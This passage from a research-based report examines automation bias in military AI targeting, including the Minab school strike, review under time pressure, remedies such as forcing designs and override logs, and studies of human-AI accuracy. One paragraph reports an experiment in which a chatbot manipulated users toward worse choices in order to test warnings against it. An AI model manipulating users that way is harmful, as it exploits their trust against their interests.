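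No public evidence establishes that AI selected the school or caused anyone to approve it. In March, 120 House Democrats asked what role AI had played in selecting targets and assessing intelligence, The National reported. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings among the causes suggested in media reports, but does not identify anything a particular AI system did. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or found the school online. That might be true if someone had told the software to check. But one of CNN's sources said that a surveillance tool had detected the changes, perhaps meaning the 2019 finding, and the information still never reached the database.

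AI may have contributed indirectly by making 1,000 strikes in a day practical, which gave commanders a reason to want the whole list ready at once. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that commanders planning 300 strikes would have waited for better intelligence.

### How a review can miss everything

The Minab reports suggest that an army can have several layers of review and catch nothing, even when no reviewer has automation bias. Part of the explanation is that a check may be useless unless the reviewer has time to finish it. Suppose it takes ten minutes to find a recent image of a building and compare it with an old one. An analyst with only seven minutes will probably do quicker checks instead, such as matching the coordinates to the database and confirming that the building belongs to a category her commander wants to attack. Halving her time from 14 minutes to seven could therefore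 remove all her chance of finding the school.

Repeating the quick checks adds little when they all use the same record. Albergotti points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the Minab building was military. In a July letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), the senator asked about the school's place on "lists of verified targets". If "verified" meant that staff had matched an entry to the database, they could have verified the target without learning that it was a school. A language model that summarised the same entry would have repeated the mistake.

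Pressure to produce targets affects what people do with their doubts. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If a headquarters counts the targets it strikes, an analyst who rejects one lowers the count and has to explain why, but will rarely hear about a wrong one they accepted. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. New targets were likely to be less obvious, so they needed more checking when commanders had more reason to want them quickly.

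If CNN's sources are right, the officers who approved the Minab list disregarded the software's warnings, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. Training analysts to be more sceptical of machines would not have helped, since the people with the authority to stop and check had decided not to.

Frequent updates make it harder for reviewers to learn a system's weaknesses. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. An analyst who has worked out that one model misreads old base maps may have to start again with a new one the following month. Kane and Chaudhry also report that the department has not expanded its testing staff to keep up with this schedule.

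Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error. He thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides. The number of children killed at Minab made the result known at once, but the mistake in the drilling-rig strike was not immediately known.

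### Does approval amount to control?

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses testified at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in Congress. They included Feldstein and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from the Pentagon. The commission also put +972's Lavender article into the record. According to Oliverio, the witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

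Hegseth responded to this kind of criticism before the Senate Armed Services Committee by saying that "we follow the law and humans make decisions". He added that "AI is not making lethal decisions", according to KTVZ. He and the witnesses could both be correct, because a person may approve every strike and still not have the time or the evidence to notice a school. The Pentagon could resolve much of the dispute by publishing how many people review targets, how long they take, and how many proposals they reject. A rejection rate near zero would be worrying, though it could also mean that staff had removed the bad targets earlier.

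Some proposals in Washington would regulate the review itself, which matters because Directive 3000.09 does not cover software like Maven. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This could catch a classifier's mistake about a drilling rig if the other source were a person with a second camera angle. It might not have saved the school, because the outdated database was a non-AI source. Requiring recent evidence independent of the original record would be more useful in both cases.

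Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the law to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive click, but it would not be enough time to open a satellite image. A similar rule for targeting software would need to allow minutes or specify which evidence a reviewer has to see.

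### Who gets the time that software saves?

Faster processing could also improve review. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who directed Project Maven, told an interviewer that before such software, people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. That leaves 18 minutes for analysis in a ten-hour shift. If software cut the gathering to half the shift, analysis would get five hours, almost 17 times as much. Even with ten times as many targets, each would get more attention than before.

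That holds only if the army keeps its staff. At Cukor's 3%, a cell of 2,000 people has the equivalent of 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 who spend half their time on analysis has the equivalent of ten. If the small cell handles the same number of targets, each target gets a sixth of the attention it used to. Cukor's figures were a rough remark about the work in general, so the sixth is only an illustration, but it shows that a cell can become much more efficient while scrutinizing each target much less.

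Software can do some of the checking too, and more thoroughly than people could. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to examine. If this flagged 5% of the 13,000 targets in Iran, twenty people could divide those 650 among themselves, spend half an hour on each, and finish after about 16 hours of work each.

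The accuracy of such flags would matter. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions such as poor weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. These figures are old, and CSIS says the system has improved dramatically. Checking against a public map is also easier than recognising a camouflaged vehicle.

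Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers don't provide them. However, the platform used before the Minab strike reportedly had such a feature, a warning that the intelligence was old. To make such a warning effective, the Pentagon could keep a flagged target off the strike list until a named person had examined recent evidence and recorded what it showed. This would slow commanders somewhat, mostly on targets with the worst information.

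## Which designs and training reduce over-reliance?

A useful remedy for over-reliance makes people less likely to follow wrong advice without slowing them down too much or making them reject too much correct advice. An army could stop its analysts from following wrong advice by telling them to reject all advice, but that would make the software useless. Researchers have tested many remedies on volunteers planning meals, reading X-rays or talking to a chatbot, but very few on people choosing targets.

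### Judging before the machine answers

The brigade's analyst sees the label "rocket launcher" before she has looked properly at the truck. Designers could instead show her the picture first and reveal the label only after she has recorded what she thinks the truck is. She could then compare the label with her own judgment.

Buçinca and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, clicking a button, or waiting 30 seconds. The researchers call these three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they are meant to make people think. The table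 gives the results for choosing the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is an estimate from the rows above it, given that the AI was right on nine of every 12 scored questions. Over 12 questions, participants using the forcing designs gained a little over half a correct answer on the three with wrong advice and lost a little under half on the other nine. This may explain why the designs reduced the damage from wrong advice without improving overall accuracy. They would suit a commander who considers destroying a drilling rig worse than missing a launcher.

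Even with forcing, people did much worse than people with no AI on questions where the AI's advice was wrong. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a recorded first answer to a simple delay.

Forming their own judgment before seeing an AI's doesn't stop people from abandoning a correct answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants interpreted images before seeing an AI's feedback. The feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. If those figures held elsewhere, the feedback would raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time, or about 42% of the time for students.

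In targeting, the analyst could still guess a hidden label, because she knows the software put the truck on her list. To remove that hint, the army would have to mix in trucks that the software had not flagged. If half the entries were unflagged, she would have to look at 80 pictures to review 40 candidates.

The time required depends on the design. A 30-second wait for each of 40 entries takes 20 minutes a day, while a careful three-minute judgment for each takes two hours. On a day with 5,000 targets, the wait alone would use more than a third of the 1.4 minutes per target calculated earlier.

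### Showing confidence, evidence and reasons

The classifier's 0.91 is a confidence score, and showing people an AI's confidence has had mixed results. Buçinca's participants who saw the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people relied more on an AI that expressed confidence. But Jovchevski and colleagues report, from earlier work, that bias tends to increase when people get no confidence information about individual decisions. A score probably helps only if it is accurate for the case at hand. If nobody has tested the classifier on a kind of truck, the screen could show "untested" instead of a score.

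Giving people access to the underlying evidence looks more promising. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. The analyst's equivalent would be a button that opened the morning's video at the moment the truck first appeared, though she would still need time to watch it.

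*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. It found that explanations may make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve their accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti think designers should instead get users to verify the advice themselves, because people who put more effort into checking accept fewer wrong recommendations.

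They also cite an earlier review that found people are more likely to trust a machine too much when its output is hard to check. The two findings are compatible. An interface should make a check easy to do and awkward to skip. Many systems do the opposite, with a large "accept" button and a video in another program. The review left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work. It also drew on fields such as healthcare, law and public administration, so its conclusions about targeting are extrapolated.

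Partial explanations, which give some of the machine's reasoning and leave the person to finish it, do seem to help. In two experiments reported in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced their over-reliance on wrong suggestions. For the analyst, a partial explanation might outline the long object on the back of the truck and leave her to decide what it is.

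Another option is to give reasons against the advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found benefits from varying the explanation with the user's trust, giving arguments for or against the AI's answer as needed. This is harder in a headquarters, because the software would need to measure each analyst's trust in it at that moment.

### Prompts, pauses and warnings

A program can also interrupt people and tell them to check the AI's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, found that several had neutral or negative effects but lists cognitive forcing among the few with positive ones. Results from newer tests are less encouraging.

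In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts, such as a news article summary, that an AI had supposedly written. The researchers had put an error into three of the five plans. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

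People who named an assumption missed the fewest errors and people who imagined a failed step missed the most, but no group differed significantly from the control group in over-reliance. Adjusting for differences between people and tasks changed the accuracy ranking, and naming an assumption was then associated with less accurate feedback than clicking "Proceed". These results are a poor basis for designing a targeting system because the direction of the effect depends on the method of analysis.

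Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it gave no clear benefit. Fischer and Schraffenberger write in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that there is no simple way to measure whether people are really thinking about a machine's advice, and they propose a questionnaire. The helpfulness ratings suggest that an army should be careful with such a questionnaire, since people may feel that a prompt has made them think when their decisions are no better.

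*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways to protect people from a manipulative chatbot. In the experiment, 150 people made choices while the chatbot tried to steer them, for example towards a more expensive hotel with lower ratings. Without help, they took the steered option 71.7% of the time. A dismissible warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When participants had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from the result with no warning or with the simple one. A briefing beforehand brought it to about 60%, a difference that might be due to chance.

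Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message, so the warning affected people's choices more than their awareness of manipulation. The experiment measured whether people followed bad advice, but a warning that also appeared beside good advice would make people less likely to follow that too. The program that triggered the warnings agreed with the researchers' script only about 80% of the time.

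It is difficult to warn people when a targeting classifier is wrong. If the army had a program that could detect the classifier's errors, it could use that program to correct them. The most useful warnings would therefore rely on facts that are easy to establish, such as the age of a photograph or the lack of tests on similar vehicles.

People also learn to ignore warnings. *Who Does What?* cites research suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. Kahn and colleagues describe the same problem in cars, noting that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software with more prominent alerts, extra checks and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.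 The safety regulator began investigating that update four months later.

One way to limit interruptions is to reserve them for people who trust the machine too much. In *Adjust for Trust*, forcing people to pause when their trust was high reduced over-reliance and made final decisions more accurate. Showing an "AI is thinking" message for ten seconds when trust was low did not correct under-reliance. A pause gives people the chance to check but doesn't make them check, as the delay on the *Vincennes* showed.

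The benefit of forcing also depends on the user. On questions where the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among Buçinca's participants who enjoy hard thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be chance. In *Communications of the ACM*'s *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, Buçinca says participants disliked the interventions, but the difference in the original ratings was small and not significant. The article also suggests that professionals in high-stakes work may accept forcing more willingly than consumers.

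### Questions and counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two further tools for people who trust a machine's advice too much. One is a "reflection machine", which asks questions about that advice without answering them. It might ask an analyst what else carries a long tube on its back, or an officer what could have changed at a building since the last inspection. The questions would vary with the user's replies, so that the user couldn't learn one answer and repeat it.

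Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that such a dialogue is no use when someone must decide within seconds, and that any compulsory reflection can become routine. They also stress that the dialogue should not count as an extra stage of approval. Developers are exploring the idea in medicine and public safety, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue for it on philosophical grounds and did not test it. The weak result for written replies in *AI Watchdog* is a reason to test the idea before relying on it.

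The other tool is a "defeater", a signal built into the system that gives a reason to doubt its output. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on the data, for example by noting that a target's record is ten years old. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as a satellite picture showing a playground. Jovchevski and colleagues think rebutting defeaters are better suited to countering automation bias.

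The warnings that officers reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike were undercutting defeaters, which supports the preference for rebutting ones. An officer can dismiss a notice that the data is old as a formality that applies to half the target list, but would find it much harder to approve a strike with a picture of a school playground on the screen. However, a person or program has to find that picture first, and too many defeaters would overload the user, who might then dismiss them all.

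IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research agency, is developing something similar for written analysis. Its REASON programme is building software that points out weak reasoning in analysts' draft reports and suggests evidence they have overlooked. Analysts usually have hours to respond, so written analysis is a more natural place to start than a list of rocket launchers.

### Defaults and planted errors

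Every approval screen has a default, which is whatever happens when the person does nothing or takes the easiest course. If the analyst can accept a target with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the default is to accept. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that requiring extensive justification for disagreement makes the machine's answer the standard against which people must defend their own judgment. The analyst would still be formally free to reject the drilling rig, but she would do it less often.

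A designer could require the operator to give a reason for accepting a target as well as for rejecting one. To accept the truck as a launcher, she would have to name something she had seen, other than the label, that identified it as one. At 20 seconds an entry, this would take about 13 minutes for 40 entries. A stricter rule would drop any target from the list unless someone approved it by a deadline, so an overworked staff would strike too few targets rather than too many. Some launchers would escape as a result, and the same default could be fatal on a ship if no one approved intercepting an incoming missile in time.

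The army could also plant errors every day to keep analysts alert. The experiment on AI plans used planted errors to measure how many people would notice them. If the army put one known mistake into each day's 40 entries, an analyst who now sees a wrong label about once in ten days would see one daily, and the software could immediately tell her whether she had caught it. The results would also give the army a rough measure of her performance. If she caught 54 of 60 planted errors over 60 working days, her true detection rate would probably be between 80% and 95%.

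This might keep her alert, but that is a guess based partly on the finding that people monitored an automated routine better when its reliability varied. The planted errors would have to resemble the classifier's real ones, or she would learn to spot the fakes. They could also make her trust the software less than she should. Most importantly, whenever she accepted a planted target, the system would have to remove it before it reached anyone who could order a strike.

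### Training on failures

The simplest training is to tell people that the machine makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified pictures of invented tissue samples with an AI's help. Warnings about the AI's errors reduced how much people adopted its bias. But after a general warning, an analyst still doesn't know which labels to doubt, and if she doubts them all equally, she will reject good ones. She needs to know the classifier's weak points, such as lone trucks on farm tracks, so that she can spend her time on the few entries where she is likely to find an error.

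Trainers can also let her experience the failures. In an exercise, she would accept the label on the drilling rig and then watch the video of the crew starting to drill. This should teach her more than a slide with an error rate, since people in the chatbot experiments relied less on the wrong model once they saw it fail. But she could overcorrect and trust the classifier too little. Romeo and Conti note that a machine's first failure can be particularly damaging to trust, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite studies in which people became averse to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. A good exercise would therefore include the classifier's successes in realistic proportion.

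In medicine, teaching people about errors in judgment has had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who learned about such errors made fewer mistakes on written cases in a randomised trial. In another study, similar training did not reduce diagnostic errors by medical students. Junior emergency doctors who were taught after going through simulations designed to trap them said they knew more about the subject, but this does not show that they made better decisions.

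Practising without the software is a remedy for lost skill more than for excessive trust, but a person who can't do the task alone can't check the machine either. This practice works only if someone supplies the right answers. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI went on to make the same kind of errors without it. Likewise, an analyst who has spent a year with a classifier that mistakes drilling masts for launch tubes may make the same mistake when she watches raw video. She should practise on images of vehicles that somebody later inspected, and new analysts should learn to read raw video before they see the classifier's labels.

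Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, so that people must show they understand a system before they depend on it. Tesla can add new abilities to a car overnight without requiring the driver to pass a test. An army that replaced its AI model every month would have to repeat at least part of the qualification each time, or accept that its analysts' knowledge of the model's weak points was out of date.

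Training can also make people overconfident. An analyst with a certificate in AI may feel able to spot any error and so check less. An army should therefore test how its courses affect decisions before training everyone.

### What the organisation rewards

The best evidence for an organisational remedy comes from another of Skitka's flight simulations. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, people who knew beforehand that they would be accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors than people who were accountable only for how well they tracked a moving target, or for nothing.

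Accountability seems to direct attention to whatever people must answer for. A headquarters that counts targets struck holds its staff accountable for the wrong thing, much like the experimenters who asked only about tracking. It would do better to count the civilian vehicles its analysts caught. This is difficult when nobody inspects the wrecks, so the army could instead hold analysts accountable for the process, by asking whether they opened the video and looked at the date of the photograph. Such rules are easy to enforce, but analysts can satisfy them by opening the video without watching it. Jovchevski and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers are sceptical about accountability.

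Adding a second reviewer is a common response to an accident. In Skitka's cockpit experiments, a second crew member made no measurable difference, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the measures with positive effects. These results may differ because of how independent the second person was, so the second reviewer should see the picture without seeing the label or the first analyst's approval. Reviewing every entry twice would double the staff time, but the brigade could limit second reviews to lone trucks on farm tracks, which make up 20 of every 400 entries and would add an hour.

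Limits on workload would make most of the other remedies more practical. Romeo and Conti cite earlier research that identified mental overload as the most important barrier to verifying a machine's output. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed a face-recognition program more often when they were most rushed, which helped them because the program was usually right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell at every level of time pressure. They were not significantly more likely to accept its errors when rushed, but the program made too few errors for a firm conclusion.

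A workload limit needs a rule for the entries that exceed it. An analyst who can spend six hours of her shift on three-minute checks can handle 120 entries. If the software proposes 200, the other 80 have to wait, go to someone else or drop off the list. The limit does not work if a commander may approve those 80 unchecked.

Commanders could use override logs to check whether analysts are free to disagree with the system. The logs should record acceptances as well as rejections, along with the time spent and the evidence opened. If they recorded only rejections, analysts would soon learn that rejecting a target drew attention. Commanders should look at the pattern across the whole unit, because an analyst who never rejects a target may be careless or may be getting the easy cases.

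### Challenge in decisions to go to war

Governments may also use AI to analyse intelligence when they decide whether to go to war. Leaders and their advisers often have days or weeks for such a decision, so they can use remedies that would be too slow for a rocket launcher. But they also face groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on a view without testing it, which could reinforce their trust in an AI system whose analysis matches their view.

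Britain has built some of the institutions needed to reduce over-reliance on AI, though for other reasons. After the Chilcot inquiry criticised the government's use of intelligence before the invasion of Iraq, the Ministry of Defence published in 2018 a handbook for planners, *The Good Operation*. Its guidance allows anyone to challenge an assumption and recommends "red teams", independent groups that look for weaknesses in a plan. In 2022 the ministry created an office of net assessment and challenge, which uses red teams and war games. The same people could question an AI system's recommendation if they had access to the data behind it.

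A red team in a distant office is easy to ignore, and one that works too closely with the planners may come to share their views. Senior leaders must also be willing to hear its bad news. Some are not, and they can use a challenge to support a conclusion they have already reached. Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon unit called the Office of Special Plans supplied an alternative reading of the intelligence. Its defenders called this healthy criticism of the CIA, but Senator Carl Levin said the office had manipulated the intelligence to support the administration's policy.

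Classes, role-playing exercises and commissioned fiction can introduce officials to the weaknesses of AI. Many senior leaders lack the time for a course, so an expert might instead brief them for a few minutes before a decision that depends heavily on AI analysis. None of these methods comes with evidence that it improves leaders' decisions.

### How the remedies stand up to time pressure

The table sorts the remedies by the conditions in which researchers have tried them. "Busy" means a simulated cockpit where students had to notice events while steering, which is still very different from combat.

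| Conditions | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, timed tasks | Accountability for accuracy | Fewer omission and commission errors |
| Busy, timed tasks | Teaching people about commission errors | Fewer wrong instructions followed |
| Busy, timed tasks | A second crew member | No measurable difference |
| Calm civilian tasks | Answering first, asking for advice or waiting for it | Less wrong advice followed, no gain in overall accuracy |
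| Calm civilian tasks | Partial explanations, clickable sources, warnings at the right moment | Less over-reliance |
| Calm civilian tasks | Full explanations, prompts to question a plan | Mixed, and sometimes harmful |
| Proposals for targeting | Reflection machines, rebutting defeaters, rejection as the default, daily planted errors | Unknown |
| Proposals for targeting | Workload limits, override logs, requalification after updates, red teams for AI advice | Unknown |

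The table does not rank the designs by merit. No study has directly tested workload limits, but there is good evidence for the problem they address. Several experiments have tested the forcing designs, all of which need time that a hurried staff does not have. An army could learn more at modest cost by using old targets whose true nature it now knows. It could give the same 400 targets to several groups of analysts, with different screens and either seven minutes or one minute per target.

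## Does adding a human reviewer make decisions better?

Better screens and training can help an analyst notice more of the software's errors. Whether her review improves the army's decisions also depends on how many good recommendations she rejects and how often the software is wrong.

### What a reviewer saves and costs

Suppose a share e of the software's recommendations are wrong. A reviewer catches a share c of those errors and wrongly rejects a share r of the correct recommendations. The errors she misses then make up a share e(1 − c) of all recommendations, and the correct ones she rejects make up a share (1 − e)r.

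The table shows this calculation for 1,000 proposed targets. The strong reviewer, like the analyst who spends three minutes on each check, catches 90% of errors and rejects 2% of correct recommendations. The weak reviewer catches 20% of errors and rejects 10% of correct recommendations.

| Software's error rate | Review | Wrong targets struck | Good targets lost | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
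| 10% | None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | Strong | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| 10% | Weak | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| 1% | None | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1% | Strong | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| 1% | Weak | 8 | 99 | 107 |

Review reduces the total number of mistakes only when the wrong strikes it prevents, ec, outnumber the good targets it loses, (1 − e)r. With the better software, even the strong reviewer roughly doubles the total. If striking a wrong target is k times as bad as losing a good one, review is worthwhile when kec is greater than (1 − e)r. For the better software, k has to be above 2.2 with strong review and above about 50 with weak review. Many people would agree that striking a school full of children is at least 50 times as bad as losing a good target, but few would say the same of an empty truck.

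The strong reviewer rejects 108 of the first 1,000 targets and the weak one rejects 110. A headquarters that published only its rejection rate would look about equally careful with either reviewer. Distinguishing the two would require testing them on targets already known to be valid or invalid.

Such a test would have to count both kinds of mistake, because scoring only the errors caught would reward a reviewer for rejecting more recommendations, right or wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell errors from correct work and how readily they reject work. The standard measure of how well they can tell the two apart is d′ = z(c) − z(r), where c is the share of errors caught, r is the share of correct recommendations rejected, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The strong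 reviewer scores about 3.3 and the weak one 0.44. If the weak reviewer's commander tells her to be more suspicious, c and r both rise. At her level of ability, she would have to reject 80% of the correct recommendations to catch 90% of the errors.

### When the person and the machine share a mistake

The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on her evidence as well as her skill. Suppose she catches 90% of the errors she can check against her own evidence, but none that come from a record she shares with the software. If 80% of the errors come from that record, c falls to 18%, and 82 of the 100 wrong targets get through. Giving her twice as long to read the same record would not help her catch more. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, sets the precondition that signs of a problem be accessible, observable and timely. The note about the changed building in Minab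 was not accessible in this sense, because it reportedly never reached the target database.

People and machines can also make the same mistake independently, because some cases confuse both. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using AI on ten datasets, including skin lesions, faked videos and hotel reviews. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie.

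The separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points, because people accepted more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person still sided with the AI 53% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the final decisions were about 12 percentage points less accurate than under the usual arrangement. An army that used this method might therefore raise its overall accuracy but also strike more wrong targets. If the analyst and the classifier both relied on an outdated map, their answers would match, and nobody would call in the second person.

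Reviewers don't necessarily allow for this overlap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its reading as independent of their own.

### How much of the decision is the operator's?

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) models an operator who approves or aborts attacks by an autonomous weapon. It measures her contribution as H(Z|Y)/H(Z), where Z is the decision to attack or not, Y is the machine's classification, and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of uncertainty about her decision that remains once the machine's classification is known. It is zero if she always follows the classification and one if the classification doesn't help predict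 her decision.

In their example, her share falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, as measured by d′, and is close to zero when the machine is three times as good. The model gives the same result whether she is in the loop or on the loop because she has the same information either way, but it ignores time pressure. These figures assume that her evidence is uncorrelated with the machine's and that she uses it perfectly, so an analyst who sees only the classifier's cropped still would probably contribute less.

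A large share isn't necessarily good, since an operator who ignored the label and tossed a coin would have a share of 1. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which the model predicted people's actual contribution well, with one exception. People who were bad at the task relied too little on a system that was much better at it, which raised r in the table.

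### When do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone.

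The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat them by 0.46, but when the AI did, the combination was worse than the AI by 0.54. One research team tested several tasks using the same design and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People's accuracy rose from 55% alone to 69% with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews, and from 81% to 90% when classifying pictures of birds. Only in the bird task did the combination beat the AI and people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

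Like the people classifying birds, analysts were more accurate than the machine in the Pentagon's 2024 figures for Maven. If a classifier became more accurate than the analysts, they would be in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews. Their approval might then lower accuracy, though it would look the same in the records.

In more than 95% of the comparisons, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as armies do with targeting software. People working with AI did worst on decisions, where they chose from a fixed set of options, with an average shortfall of 0.27. Approving a target is this kind of task. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, though this could be chance. Drafting a plan of attack is closer to these tasks.

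These averages count every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that when rare errors have extremely serious consequences, it may be worth including people who are less accurate than the AI if they reduce those errors. Whether people or the AI perform better alone is also easier to determine after an experiment than before a war.

### Evidence from newer models

More capable AI has not changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and by late October the agents had extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone, with an effect size of 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, the combination fell short of whichever did better alone, the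 people or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 after the researchers excluded outlying experiments.

Human-AI combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. In targeting, the software could find every image of a building and sort the images by date, leaving the analyst to decide what the building is. At present, the software often identifies the building first, and the analyst then makes the same judgment.

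Some experiments find that people and AI together do better than either alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order, with suggestions from a conventional planning program. Those who also had a language model's help did about 10% better than people without the model or the model without people, whichever performed better.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found that people answered questions much more accurately when they could converse with an AI. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with a small Llama model, which scored 39%, raised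 it by an estimated 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the Llama result shows that an AI can improve people's accuracy even when it is less accurate than they are.

The same researchers analysed 65,840 answers from experiments where people received the AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. In these experiments, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. A screen with a label and an "accept" button is much closer to this setup than to a conversation. An analyst who could ask why the classifier had ruled out a drilling rig might do better, although a fluent model's replies could also persuade her to drop a correct doubt, as happened with some of the students described earlier.

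### Rules that make weak systems acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that a requirement for human review can do harm even when officials follow it. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents, mostly about civilian uses such as courts, policing and welfare. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" oversight. He found that most of the evidence suggested people could not do what these policies asked. In London, for example, police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

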